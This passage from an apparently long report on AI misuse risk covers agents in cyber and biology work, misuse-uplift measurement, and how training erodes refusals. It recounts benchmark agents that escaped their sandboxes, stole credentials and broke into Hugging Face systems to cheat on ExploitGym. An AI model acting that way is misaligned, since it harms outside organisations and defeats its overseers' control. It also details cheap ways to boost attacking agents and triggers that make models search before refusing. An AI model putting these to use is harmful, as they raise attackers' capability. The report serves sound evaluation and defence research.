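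Refusals and content filters blocked many requests to the closed models. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 declined every request to run the prediction task on one of the two viral proteins. The open-weight models rarely refused the questions about choosing software, so an attacker could use them for that step.

These were simple computer exercises. The researchers did not check whether any protein the agents designed would work, and left out the filtering and laboratory testing that a real project would need. *Five Things* (2026), a biodefence newsletter, praises the experimental set-up but warns against generalising beyond it.

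Another test suggests that agents can do more demanding work. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) introduced ABC-Bench, which tests agents on harmless and dual-use computer-based biology tasks. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* compares the results with those of PhD biologists. Leading models matched or beat the biologists on well-documented technical procedures, had mixed results on tasks that needed creativity, and could not automate the whole process.

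Such results complicate an older view of biological risk, in which chatbots mainly helped novices and specialised design software mainly helped experts. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that agents blur this division, because an agent that can run the specialised software may help both groups. In *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, expects agents to coordinate several such programs across long projects. To do so, agents would need to sustain long tasks, an ability the RAND exercises hardly tested.

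### When the agent oversteps

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 took skills similar to those used in the espionage campaign, but nobody asked for it. OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks, to measure how well its models could turn software flaws into working attacks. It had switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber work to see the models' full ability. The agents worked in sandboxes meant to keep them off the internet. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, but most of the damage came from a research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and never intended to release.

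The sandboxes could fetch software packages through a shared internal service. From 8 July, agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in that service to reach the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions to their tasks and found its users' login credentials exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July, they used these credentials and further flaws to run code on Hugging Face's production systems and download four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the models broke into four accounts on four services in total.

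The agents were trying to cheat on the benchmark. It had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved in OpenAI's tests, and some of those may have been impossible. The agents had turned the package service into a message board, where they shared credentials and methods. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents were more likely to join the discussion when they had longer to work.

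Training had encouraged this behaviour. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI found that agents probed systems outside their task more often as one training run progressed. As with the rewritten tests in the previous section, the reward did not depend on how the agent got its result.

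OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test that was using the package service improperly, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. The service crashed on 4 July, and OpenAI found that someone or something had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI made repairs and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, a day before the agents got out again. It did not link its own agents to the Hugging Face intrusion until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

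This was overstepping because OpenAI wanted the agents to attack only targets inside the test. As with the K2 agents that reached private repositories, vetting users would not have helped, but stronger isolation, removing impossible tasks, and not rewarding agents for leaving their assigned systems would have. In later experiments, OpenAI also found that its production harness and standing instructions could make agents more than a hundred times less likely to compromise outside infrastructure. The incident is still relevant to misuse because a malicious user with a comparable model and no safeguards could order such an attack deliberately.

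Anthropic has reported three incidents of its own, in which models being tested in another company's environment reached real organisations' systems. Siddik notes that the models were told the environment was an offline simulation, although it had a live internet connection. The agents are harder to blame in those cases because they had reason to think the targets weren't real. Siddik treats all these accounts as preliminary because organisations involved in the incidents wrote them.

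### Reasons for doubt

The companies' own accounts support much of the sceptics' case. Anthropic says that none of the cyber operations in its 2026 report depended on an entirely novel technique. The attackers used familiar methods such as stolen credentials, unpatched devices and phishing, and people still chose the targets and decided how to profit. In October 2025, OpenAI saw no evidence that its models were giving attackers novel offensive capabilities, according to IT Brew (2025). Happe and colleagues reviewed abuse reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found that attackers mostly used models to speed up their existing work.

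Speed and cost can matter as much as novelty, however. A criminal who wants money has reason to attack when

p · V > c

where p is the chance of success, V is the payoff and c is the cost of trying. Suppose an attack on a small firm succeeds one time in fifty and yields $10,000, so that it is worth $200 on average. If it takes $1,000 of skilled labour, the firm is safe because it isn't worth attacking. If an agent cuts the cost to $50, the same old technique becomes profitable against that firm and thousands like it. The need for human decisions limits such attacks less than it seems to, since one person can review the work of many agents.

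Recent cases also weaken the sceptics' factual claims. Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates, whose agents searched network devices and found more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. Happe and colleagues cite a July 2026 ransomware attack as the first documented case in which a model performed the entire operation.

The objection about self-reporting is stronger. After Anthropic published its September report, The National (2026) quoted a social media user who complained that the company's claims "cannot be verified". Anthropic chose which cases to publish and says they aren't typical. It also has a commercial interest in appearing vigilant and technically advanced. Outsiders can't check the 80–90% estimate without access to Anthropic's records.

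Some of the evidence has outside support. Hugging Face detected and disclosed the July intrusion before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. Microsoft had already described the hotel Wi-Fi attacks that Anthropic attributed to the Russian group, and RAND ran its own tests. It is therefore reasonable to believe that attackers are using agents in serious operations. But case reports can't show what the same people would have managed without the model. The hacktivist got into at least 14 organisations with Claude, and nobody knows how many a determined person could have entered with ordinary hacking tools.

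## Measuring what the training adds to misuse

A controlled test can show what difference one round of training made, which case reports cannot. The developer saves a copy of the model before the training, gives the saved and trained versions the same tasks, and compares their scores.

That comparison alone does not give the misuse uplift, which is how much more a malicious person can do with the trained model than with what was already available. The developer also has to test the models an attacker could use instead. Let S(m, h, b) be the share of a fixed set of harmful tasks that model m completes in harness h with budget b, which covers the number of attempts, the steps in each attempt and the computing time. Then

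training gain = S(trained, h, b) − S(untrained, h, b)

misuse uplift ≈ S(trained, h, b) − S(best alternative, h, b)

The best alternative is usually the strongest open-weight model. If training raises a model's score from 20% to 35% but an open-weight model already scores 40%, the training gain is 15 points, yet releasing the model gives attackers little unless it is cheaper to run. If the untrained model scored 60% and was already the best available, a five-point gain from training is all uplift. The second formula is approximate because the scores measure an agent working alone, while a real attacker adds their own skills and faces defences that the test may leave out.

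### Five ways to improve an attacking agent

An attacker can also improve a model after downloading it, so its score on release day may understate the risk. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) measured how much someone could improve a model with a small computing budget and no outside help. The Princeton-led team ran Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open-weight coding model, in an existing harness for security puzzles, after removing the tool that let the agent give up.

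The puzzles came from "capture the flag" competitions, in which players break into a program or decode a file to find a hidden string, the flag. InterCode CTF has 100 puzzles from a high-school competition, NYU CTF has 200 from a university one, and Cybench has 40 from four harder competitions. The team dropped ten InterCode puzzles that no agent could solve, mostly because they relied on servers that had shut down. It split the other 90 into 54 for practice and 36 for testing.

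| Method | What the attacker does | Is it training? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | Runs the agent again from the start until it succeeds | No |
| More rounds | Lets each attempt continue for more steps | No |
| Prompt refinement | Has the model read its last failure and write advice for the next attempt | No |
| Self-training | Fine-tunes the model on its own successful attempts | Yes |
| Workflow refinement | Has the model redesign the harness's procedure, and keeps the version that does best in practice | No |

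Only self-training changes the model's weights. The other methods would work on a model with no new training, so to isolate the effect of training, a developer has to apply them equally to both copies.

Self-training needed surprisingly little data. One run through the practice puzzles produced 33 successful trajectories, and fine-tuning the model on them improved its results on the test puzzles. This is the imitation training described earlier, using examples the model produced itself.

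### Counting repeated attempts

An agent that solves a puzzle one time in four is unreliable, but it may be good enough for an attacker who can keep trying. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If an agent makes n attempts at a puzzle and c succeed, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn at random from the n are all failures. Wei and colleagues normally ran 12 attempts at each puzzle and averaged the results over all the puzzles. For a puzzle with 3 successes in 12, the estimates are as follows.

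| k | Calculation | pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 − 9/12 | 25% |
| 2 | 1 − 36/66 | 45% |
| 5 | 1 − 126/792 | 84% |
| 10 | 1 − 0/66 | 100% |

The last row is 100% only because nine of the twelve attempts failed, so any ten of them must include a success. The estimate is therefore unreliable when k is close to n, and a developer who wants to estimate the chance of success within ten tries should run many more than twelve.

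The right k depends on the target. Someone looking for a flaw in a program copied to their own computer can retry as often as they like, but someone attacking a login page that locks accounts after a few failures may get one chance, so pass@1 is the better guide there. Pass@k also assumes that the attacker can recognise a success, which is usually easy in hacking because the attacker either gets in or doesn't. It is harder in fraud, where a victim who has seen one unconvincing message may distrust the next.

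### What eight GPU-hours bought

The original agent had a pass@1 of 58% on the InterCode test puzzles. Wei and colleagues then gave each method eight hours of computing on an H100, a data-centre GPU, at a cost of less than $36. The best results were more than 40% higher in relative terms, which means a score above about 81%.

Prompt refinement did best. The budget allowed up to 15 rounds of refinement or 33 repetitions of the original agent. But these results count a puzzle as solved if any attempt succeeds, while the 58% allows only one attempt. Much of the 40% therefore comes from having more chances, and none of it should count as a gain from training.

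Self-training used 7.1 of the eight GPU-hours, including 4.3 for fine-tuning, and left little for retries. It was a poor choice for attacking one target that allows many attempts. It makes more sense for an attacker who has many targets and needs to train only once, or for one who gets a single try at each target.

Ten passes through the 33 trajectories gave a higher pass@1 on the practice puzzles than five, but the model's attempts became more alike, and it did worse when it had many tries. A developer who reports only pass@1, or only pass@k for a large k, could miss either the decline over many tries or the improvement in single-try reliability.

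The scores come from a 2024 model tested on puzzles written mostly for teenagers. A current model that already solves 95% of such a set can't improve by 40% on it. The broader finding is less dated: a test that ignores inexpensive improvements to a model can badly underestimate what an attacker could do with it.

### Training aimed at security puzzles

Two other projects from 2025 trained models specifically to solve such puzzles. *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this without any working puzzles. The team collected 6,188 published accounts by competitors of how they had solved a puzzle. One copy of the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3-0324 acted as the competitor. Another copy, which was given the published solution, simulated the computer by making up plausible output for each command, and sometimes gave a hint. After filtering out runs that missed the flag or looked unrealistic,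 the team had 9,464 trajectories for imitation training.

In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) used real software instead. They took 658 puzzles from a public archive and built a pipeline that packages each in its own sandbox in about half a second. Two open-weight models then attempted the puzzles, sometimes with published solutions as hints. The team kept 486 successful trajectories from 274 puzzles.

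Both projects tested Qwen3 models of three sizes, measured in billions of parameters, on 323 puzzles from the three collections Wei and colleagues used. The table gives the percentage each model solved.

| Model | Before training | After Cyber-Zero | After CTF-Dojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3 | 23.2 | 18.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.1 | 29.1 | 25.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 22.0 | 33.4 | 31.9 |

Cyber-Zero's training raised the largest model's score by 11.4 points, from 71 puzzles solved to 108. CTF-Dojo achieved most of that gain with about a twentieth of the trajectories. The commands in CTF-Dojo's trajectories had actually been run, which may have made them better examples, but the two projects also used different puzzles and teacher models.

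The gain is smaller when the trained models are compared with a model anyone could already download. In the same harness, DeepSeek-V3-0324 solved 30.3% of the puzzles without any of this training. Cyber-Zero's best model beat it by 3.1 points and CTF-Dojo's by 1.6. On Cybench, the professional-level set, DeepSeek solved 27.5% and the two trained models solved 17.5% each. Releasing the trained models therefore added little to the best score an attacker could get, although a 32-billion-parameter model is much cheaper to run than DeepSeek.

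The methods could add more to misuse than the models did, because someone could apply them to a stronger starting model. Neither project shows how much such a model would improve. A developer who publishes a method should test it on the strongest open-weight model it can afford to train, since an attacker would probably start with that model.

### Real vulnerabilities in a general training mix

By 2026, developers were also training general-purpose models in security skills. The electronics and car company Xiaomi released MiMo-V2.6 that September. Franzen (2026), in *'Better than DeepSeek'*, reports that its larger version, Pro, ranked first among open-weight models on an index of general ability run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. According to *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the technical report by Xiaomi's LLM-Core team, 68% of the reinforcement-learning tasks were coding and 4% were cybersecurity.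 Each training step used 1,568 tasks with 16 attempts at each, so if the batches followed that mix, about 1,000 attempts per step were at security tasks.

In these tasks, the agent gets a real program with a known flaw and has to construct an input that triggers it. Defenders do this to confirm a bug before fixing it, but attackers can also do it as a first step in turning a bug report into an attack.

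The skill is easy to train because a computer can check the result. The program runs with a sanitizer, a tool that detects memory errors and reports their type and location. The checker compares this report with the one for the original flaw and gives a reward only if the type of error and the function where the program crashed both match. Both must match because a complex program may crash in dozens of unrelated ways. The check takes almost no compute and gives the same result every time, whereas Xiaomi found that a language-model judge did not always give the same result. OSS-Fuzz, a project that searches open-source software for bugs, supplies tens of thousands of confirmed flaws to train on.

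With such a checker, a developer can use GRPO without a security expert to grade the attempts. Many other harmful skills are harder to train this way because success is harder to check. For example, a developer can't automatically confirm that a designed toxin would work or that a stranger would fall for a scam.

The scores are much higher than those of the previous generation, MiMo-V2.5-Pro. The table also includes scores for Flash, the smaller version of V2.6, and any scores Xiaomi gives for OpenAI's closed model GPT-5.6 Sol.

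| Test | What the agent must do | V2.5-Pro | V2.6-Flash | V2.6-Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Trigger a known flaw | 40.0 | 95.1 | 94.0 | – |
| MiMo Cyber Bench | Xiaomi's in-house security test | 0.0 | 77.2 | 80.2 | – |
| SEC Bench Pro | Trigger a complex flaw from a bug report | 17.7 | 47.5 | 66.3 | 79.1 |
| ExploitGym | Turn a flaw into a working attack | 0.2 | 6.0 | 17.8 | 30.3 |
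| ExploitBench | Advance through the stages of an attack | 16.6 | 25.3 | 47.9 | 78.5 |

Xiaomi corrected errors in CyberGym before using it, so its scores aren't comparable with other companies' results. Triggering a software vulnerability is also much easier than exploiting it. Flash scored slightly higher than Pro on CyberGym but got only a third of Pro's score on ExploitGym.

The table cannot show how much of the improvement came from the 4%, because Xiaomi changed several stages of training between the two generations. After reinforcement learning, it also combined skills from several specialised teacher models. Performance on the in-house security test rose during reinforcement learning, so that stage probably contributed. ClawBeat's *Xiaomi's affordable flagship AI leads the open models* (2026) reports that Anthropic accuses Xiaomi of illegally distilling Claude. If the accusation is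 true, some of the skill may have come from Claude.

A smaller experiment in *MiMo-V2.6* separates the stages better. Xiaomi started with Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model that scored 5.7 on a small in-house test of triggering flaws. Imitation training on MiMo's trajectories, about 14% of them on security by token count, raised the score by 25.6 points to 31.3. Reinforcement learning on about 1,000 vulnerability tasks added another 15.7 points, bringing it to 47.0. The test tasks resemble the training tasks, so the gain on less familiar security work could be smaller.

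Xiaomi has released much of this publicly. TechNode's *Xiaomi open-sources MiMo-V2.6 models after scaling reinforcement learning* (2026) describes the series as open source, and Xiaomi's download page, *MiMo-V2.6*, offers the weights of Pro, Flash and the 9-billion-parameter model after imitation training. The company also released its training software and about 7,000 tasks with their checkers, including the 1,000 tasks on vulnerabilities. A user can therefore repeat the last stage of the small experiment and reach 47.0, so an uplift estimate for the 9B model should start from there rather than from 31.3.

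Xiaomi compares MiMo with its predecessor and several closed models, but not with other companies' open-weight models, the comparison that matters most for uplift. The gap between V2.5-Pro and V2.6-Pro equals the uplift only if V2.5-Pro was the best free alternative, which is unlikely given how low it scored.

### Where measurements go wrong

A developer can easily underestimate a model by not trying hard enough to draw out its abilities. Wei and colleagues reviewed earlier security tests, including those that OpenAI and Anthropic had published for models such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Several allowed repeated attempts, from 10 to 30 in the companies' and governments' tests, but none tried prompt refinement, self-training or workflow refinement. The team recommends increasing the number of attempts and rounds until the score stops rising, and publishing evidence that it has stopped. In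 the team's own single-attempt tests on InterCode, the score stopped rising after 40 rounds.

Refusals can hide ability too, because an agent that declines a task scores zero, just like one that can't do it. For this reason, OpenAI switched off its models' safeguards when testing them on ExploitGym. The same precaution makes sense for an open-weight model, since anyone who downloads it can try to train the refusals away.

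Another mistake is to test only harmless tasks and assume that harmful ones follow the same pattern. MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored slightly higher than MiMo-V2.6-Flash on DeepSWE, a test of long software-engineering jobs (71.9 against 67.9), but almost twice as high on ExploitBench and three times as high on ExploitGym. A developer who saw only the DeepSWE results might think the two models posed about the same risk.

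Differences between harnesses can also be mistaken for gains from training. Xiaomi tested Qwen3.5-9B in seven harnesses before and after imitation training. The table shows the scores for two of them on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software.

| Harness | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi's mini-harness 2 | 36.4 | 63.9 | 27.5 |
| mini-swe-agent | 60.6 | 65.3 | 4.7 |

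The weights in each column are the same, yet the apparent gain is almost six times larger in one harness. The untrained model seems to have performed poorly in mini-harness 2, and much of what it learned in training may have been how to use that harness. A developer who tested the untrained model in mini-harness 2 and the trained one in mini-swe-agent would report a gain of 28.9 points, mostly from changing the harness.

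Using one harness for both models avoids that error, but the result still depends on which harness the developer picks. An attacker would use whichever harness works best for each model, so an uplift estimate should compare the models' best scores, which for these two harnesses are 60.6 and 65.3. CTF-Dojo tested its models in the same harness that it used to generate their training trajectories, so some of the 32B model's 9.9-point gain may come from familiarity with that harness rather than skill at finding flaws.

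### Whether ordinary tool training transfers

Most papers on tool training test models on search, customer service, coding or other legitimate work. Researchers could also measure harmful skills but usually don't, so readers have to guess whether the gains carry over to misuse.

The most direct evidence suggests that training a model to fix software bugs may not make it better at security tasks. Zhuo and colleagues tested two SWE-agent-LM models, which other researchers had trained to fix bugs, on 323 security puzzles. The smaller model solved none. The larger one solved 12.7%, while a general-purpose Qwen2.5 model of the same size solved 23.2%. Zhuo and colleagues concluded that debugging skills do not transfer to cybersecurity.

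Their own later results complicate that conclusion. They gave all four models the same Cyber-Zero training and tested them again.

| Model | Before Cyber-Zero | After Cyber-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 10.8 | 16.8 |
| SWE-agent-LM, 7B | 0 | 16.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 23.2 | 27.9 |
| SWE-agent-LM, 32B | 12.7 | 26.3 |

The gap almost disappeared. The software training had made the models bad at following instructions in an unfamiliar harness, a failure the team saw when it read the smaller model's attempts, but it had probably not destroyed their ability to solve security puzzles. The software-trained models still did not perform better, so the results give no sign that learning to fix bugs helped the models learn to exploit bugs.

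These were small models from 2025 with narrow training. Developers now vary the tools and harnesses to prevent this kind of overfitting, as the K2 team did. Xiaomi trained MiMo in four harnesses, and its average coding score in three others it had not practised with also rose, from about 50% to 66%. The 9B experiment also hints at transfer. Xiaomi trained one copy on "knowledge work", such as analysing documents and preparing reports, and its score on Terminal Bench 2.1 rose from 37.1 to 52.8. That benchmark tests solving problems from a computer's command line, which attackers also use. But all of these tests used legitimate tasks, so the gains don't establish that the model also became better at attacks.

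The evidence for or against transfer is therefore weak. It doesn't justify assuming that a method is harmless because it was tested only with harmless tools, or that every gain on office work also improves a model's ability to hack.

Xiaomi trained separate copies of its 9B model on coding, security, knowledge work and visual design, but reported each copy's results only for its own field. Testing the coding and knowledge-work copies on the security tasks could show, for this one model, whether training on ordinary work also improves performance on security tasks. The test would be cleaner if the training started from the original Qwen3.5-9B, since Xiaomi's imitation data already included security work, and if the test used harnesses that none of the copies had seen. Other researchers could do this with the tasks and checkers that Xiaomi has released.

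## Checking whether the training weakened refusals

Training can make a model more dangerous without teaching it any new harmful skill, by making it less likely to refuse. Developers therefore need to measure not only what abilities the model gained, but also how its handling of harmful requests changed. This is easy to get wrong because a model may decline a request in words while carrying it out through tool calls.

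### Why harmless training can weaken refusals

Developers usually instruction-tune a model before training it to use tools. Instruction tuning teaches the model to follow requests and to refuse or redirect harmful ones. If a user asks how to launder money, for example, the model might decline and offer to explain the legal consequences instead.

Reinforcement learning for search instead teaches the model to write queries that closely repeat the question. Such queries often find the answer to a trivia question, so an outcome reward makes them more common. If a user then asks how to launder money, the same habit leads the model to search for how to launder money. The training tasks include no harmful requests, so the model is never rewarded for redirecting one.

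Imitation training can also weaken refusals. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) trained models on harmless examples of web browsing or coding, then gave them both harmless and harmful tasks. The table shows percentages for four of the models before and after training.

| Model and training | Harmless tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
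|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, web | 2.4 → 22.4 | 23.8 → 61.9 | 31.8 → 7.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, web | 3.0 → 7.3 | 14.3 → 57.1 | 3.2 → 12.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini, coding | 41.1 → 70.2 | 30.1 → 42.0 | 40.1 → 37.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, coding | 50.8 → 83.9 | 50.2 → 77.8 | 19.9 → 3.2 |

All four models completed more harmful tasks after training, and Llama and Gemini refused far fewer. Qwen refused more often but completed four times as many harmful tasks, presumably because it had become better at operating websites. A developer who counts only completed harmful tasks can't tell whether a model has become more compliant or just more capable.

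Models with weakened refusals may still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones internally. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models on harmless data, producing 138 versions. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. General instruction-following examples caused most of this weakening, while maths problems and medical questions usually had little effect.

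The team also trained a simple classifier on each original model's internal activity to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The classifier still worked almost perfectly, without retraining, on the fine-tuned versions' activity at the end of the request, even for a model that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. The activity for the two kinds of request became more similar only at the last token before the answer. The fine-tuned models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones but were less likely to refuse. Cao and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning, and they do not claim that the internal change caused the change in behaviour.

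### When the model searches first

Yang and colleagues tested reinforcement learning directly. They trained four instruction-tuned models to answer factual questions by searching. One was a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, and the others were Qwen models with 7, 14 and 32 billion. They used GRPO and PPO, an older algorithm that trains a separate model to estimate how good each attempt is. The reward depended mainly on a correct final answer, with smaller amounts for correct formatting and for finding the answer in the search results. The models could search either a copy of Wikipedia or the web.

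The team then collected 1,170 harmful instructions from four public benchmarks, on subjects such as cybercrime and fake news. It used 871 for the main tests and for developing a remedy, and held back the other 299. Another language model judged the responses on three scales from 0 to 100, where higher is safer:

- refusal, or how firmly the model declined;
- answer safety, or how harmless the whole response was;
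- search safety, or how harmless each search query was.

Training seemed to have done little harm, judging by refusals alone. With Wikipedia search, the 7B Qwen's refusal score rose from 91.8 to 92.5 after training, and Llama's rose from 96.2 to 97.1. With web search, Qwen's score fell from 95.8 to 91.1. These scores are average ratings, not percentages of requests refused.

The search queries were more worrying. After training, the 14B Qwen scored 94.5 for refusal but only 22.8 for search safety. It declined requests but still sent harmful queries to the search engine.

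The researchers then added a simple trigger that made the model search before it could refuse. Some versions were instructions any user could give, while others required control over how the model's response began. The 7B Qwen's search safety fell from 72.3 to as low as 22.7, a drop of 68.6%, and Llama's fell from 37.5 to 11.4, a drop of 69.6%. Refusal and answer safety fell by at most 23.8% and 31.8%. In the money-laundering example, the starting Qwen made one safe search and stopped, while the trained one made three harmful searches, each about a different step.

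Yang and colleagues describe the largest drops as relative to the starting models, but their detailed results show that these figures compare each trained model's scores with and without the trigger. The starting models also did badly when triggered, scoring 37.0 for Qwen and 22.5 for Llama in a related experiment. The trained models' worst scores were roughly 15 and 11 points lower. This comparison is imprecise because the figures come from different experiments, but it suggests that much of the weakness was there before search training made it worse.

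### Penalising harmful searches during training

A model computes a long list of numbers, its hidden state, at every token. Yang and colleagues recorded the starting model's hidden state h at the point where a search begins, and compared the averages for harmful and harmless searches:

d = mean(h | harmful search) − mean(h | harmless search)

They then scaled d to length 1 so that it represents only a direction. Shifting the hidden states along this direction changed what the model searched for. In the starting Qwen, it raised search safety under the trigger from 36.1 to 64.5, often because the model added words such as "legal consequences" to its query. By step 200 of search training, the trained models' hidden states were about 2.5 times as far towards the harmful end as the starting models'.

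The team used the same direction to change the reward:

r = r_task − λ · max(0, ĥ · d)

Here r_task is the usual reward for a correct answer, and λ sets the size of the penalty. A frozen copy of the starting model processes each attempt up to the point where a search begins, and ĥ is its hidden state scaled to length 1. The product ĥ · d measures how far that state points in the harmful direction. The team set λ to 16, so if the reward for a correct answer is 1 and the product is 0.04, the penalty is 0.64 and the final reward is 0.36.

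The penalty worked with only harmless training questions, because about 10% of Qwen's queries and 14% of Llama's fell slightly on the harmful side. It added 0.3% to the computation in each training step and had little effect on the models' accuracy. Penalising a random direction instead did not help.

The researchers report that the penalty restored safety only to the level the starting models had under the trigger. Search safety reached 39.7 for Qwen and 24.8 for Llama, which is still poor. The penalty therefore seems to prevent the damage from search training without fixing the weakness the models already had. The researchers did not test the penalty against attacks designed to get around it, or with tools other than search.

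### Refusing in words and calling the tool anyway

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, studied the decision to call a tool. They paired 296 harmful requests with relevant web pages and gave each model a tool that could fetch the page. As a harmless comparison, they asked each model to summarise the same page.

On the harmful requests, GPT-4.1 called the tool 44.1% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 38.2% and Claude Haiku 4.5 21.3%. All three called it on 93–99% of the harmless requests. Seven small open models called it on between 7.8% and 89.9% of the harmful requests. In 33.6% of those harmful calls, the model also wrote a refusal in the same turn, so someone checking only the text would have counted these cases as safe.

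Fetching a page isn't necessarily harmful, and a content moderator might have a good reason to do it. But a written refusal doesn't reverse a payment the tool has already sent.

Counting only tool calls would also be a mistake, because a model can give a harmful answer from memory. The overall rate of harmful responses has two parts:

P(harm) = P(call) · P(harm | call) + P(no call) · P(harm | no call)

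Mistral-7B responded harmfully to about 67% of harmful requests, although it looked cautious because it called the tool on only 7.8% of them. Its responses after those calls were all harmful, which accounts for 7.8 percentage points of the total. The other 59.5 points come from requests where it made no call, 64.5% of which received harmful responses.

Access to tools can itself reduce refusals. Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, gave harmful requests to 11 models that handle images and text. Every model refused less often when it could use tools for tasks such as zooming in on an image or reading the text in it. Claude Opus 4.7 failed to refuse 20.8% of the requests without tools and 25.5% with them, and GPT-5.4's rate rose from 14.6% to 16.8%. The models' weights were the same in both conditions. A developer who tested the starting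 model as a chatbot and the trained model as an agent could easily blame the training for a drop in refusals caused by access to tools.

### Training an explicit choice to refuse

Multi-step tasks need a different kind of benchmark from single questions. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly et al., 2024) contains 110 harmful tasks in 11 categories, including fraud, cybercrime and harassment. Versions with less detail or with hints bring the total to 440. The tools are simulated, so an agent that completes a task doesn't hurt anyone.

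Each harmful task has a harmless counterpart on the same subject. For example, one task is to order a forged passport, and its counterpart is to report a lost passport to a consulate. Hand-written rules check most of the agent's work, such as whether it called the right tools in the right order. A language model judges only narrow questions, such as whether a phishing e-mail is plausible. A separate judge checks all of the agent's messages for refusals, because an agent sometimes refuses only after it has used several tools.

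*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) used AgentHarm to test MOSAIC, a method that trains agents to choose explicitly between acting and refusing. At each step, the agent writes a plan and may add a safety check. It then calls a tool, gives a final answer, or calls a refusal tool that ends the task. Ordinary search training treats a refusal as a failed attempt, but MOSAIC can reward it.

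The reward comes mainly from a language model that compares four attempts at the same task in pairs and picks the safer and more appropriate one. An attempt gets 1 point for each win and half a point for each tie, up to 3 points. Correct formatting adds up to 2 more, and overlong turns lose points. GRPO updates the model using the totals. The model learns nothing from GRPO when every attempt in a group gets the same reward, which is less likely with pairwise comparisons than with labelling each attempt "appropriate" or "inappropriate".

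The table shows AgentHarm results for four open models before and after this training. The harm score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the harmful tasks the agent completed.

| Model | Harmful tasks refused | Harm score | Harmless tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74% → 87% | 0.18 → 0.09 | 13% → 15% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 86% → 89% | 0.09 → 0.08 | 13% → 23% |
| Phi-4 | 94% → 88% | 0.06 → 0.09 | 43% → 19% |
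| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 98% → 98% | 0.02 → 0.03 | 34% → 39% |

Before MOSAIC, Phi-4 refused almost every harmful task, but it also refused 43% of the harmless ones. MOSAIC made it much more useful and somewhat less safe. Whether that is a good trade depends on what the agent will do. A developer who tested only harmful tasks would see the loss of safety but miss the gain in usefulness.

Some of the smaller changes may be due to chance. When the team trained Qwen2.5-7B six more times with identical settings, the share of harmful tasks it refused ranged from 75% to 94%. But the explicit safety check seems to matter, because a version trained without it refused only 59%, well below that range.

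A simpler approach is to train the model on written refusals and hope that its tool calls improve too. Nawal and colleagues tried this with 80 harmful requests and 80 harmless ones. In three of their seven open models, harmful tool calls fell by 20 to 62 percentage points while the models still made at least 94.9% of the harmless calls. Two others stopped making harmful calls, but only because the training had broken their tool use, and they no longer called the tool for harmless requests either.

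### A before-and-after test

A developer can check refusals with the same before-and-after comparison used for abilities, giving both versions of the model harmful tasks and their harmless counterparts. Both versions need the same harness, tools and instructions, because refusal rates from different set-ups are a poor basis for judging what training did. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that GPT-4o refused 48.9% of AgentHarm's harmful tasks, while Agarwal and colleagues recorded no refusals when they ran it without their refusal tool.

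| Score | What to count | Worrying change |
|---|---|---|
| Written refusals | Harmful tasks the agent declines at any point | Falls |
| Harmful tool calls | Harmful tasks in which at least one call furthers the harm | Rises, even if written refusals hold steady |
| Harmful results | Harmful tasks that end in a harmful answer or action, with or without a tool call | Rises |
| Wrongly refused tasks | Harmless twins the agent declines | Rises |
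| Completed harmless tasks | Harmless twins the agent finishes | Falls |

If harmful results and completed harmless tasks both rise while refusals stay the same, the model has probably become more capable rather than more willing to help with harm. That is still a risk, but better refusal training would address only part of it.

The developer should run both the starting model and the trained model on every task twice, once normally and once with a trigger that makes the agent use a tool early. The two models should then be compared separately in each condition. Suppose the starting model makes harmful tool calls on 10% of tasks normally and 40% with the trigger, and the trained model does so on 12% and 65%. Training therefore raised the rate by 2 percentage points in normal use and 25 with the trigger. The 53-point difference between the trained model's two rates would greatly exaggerate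 the effect of training.

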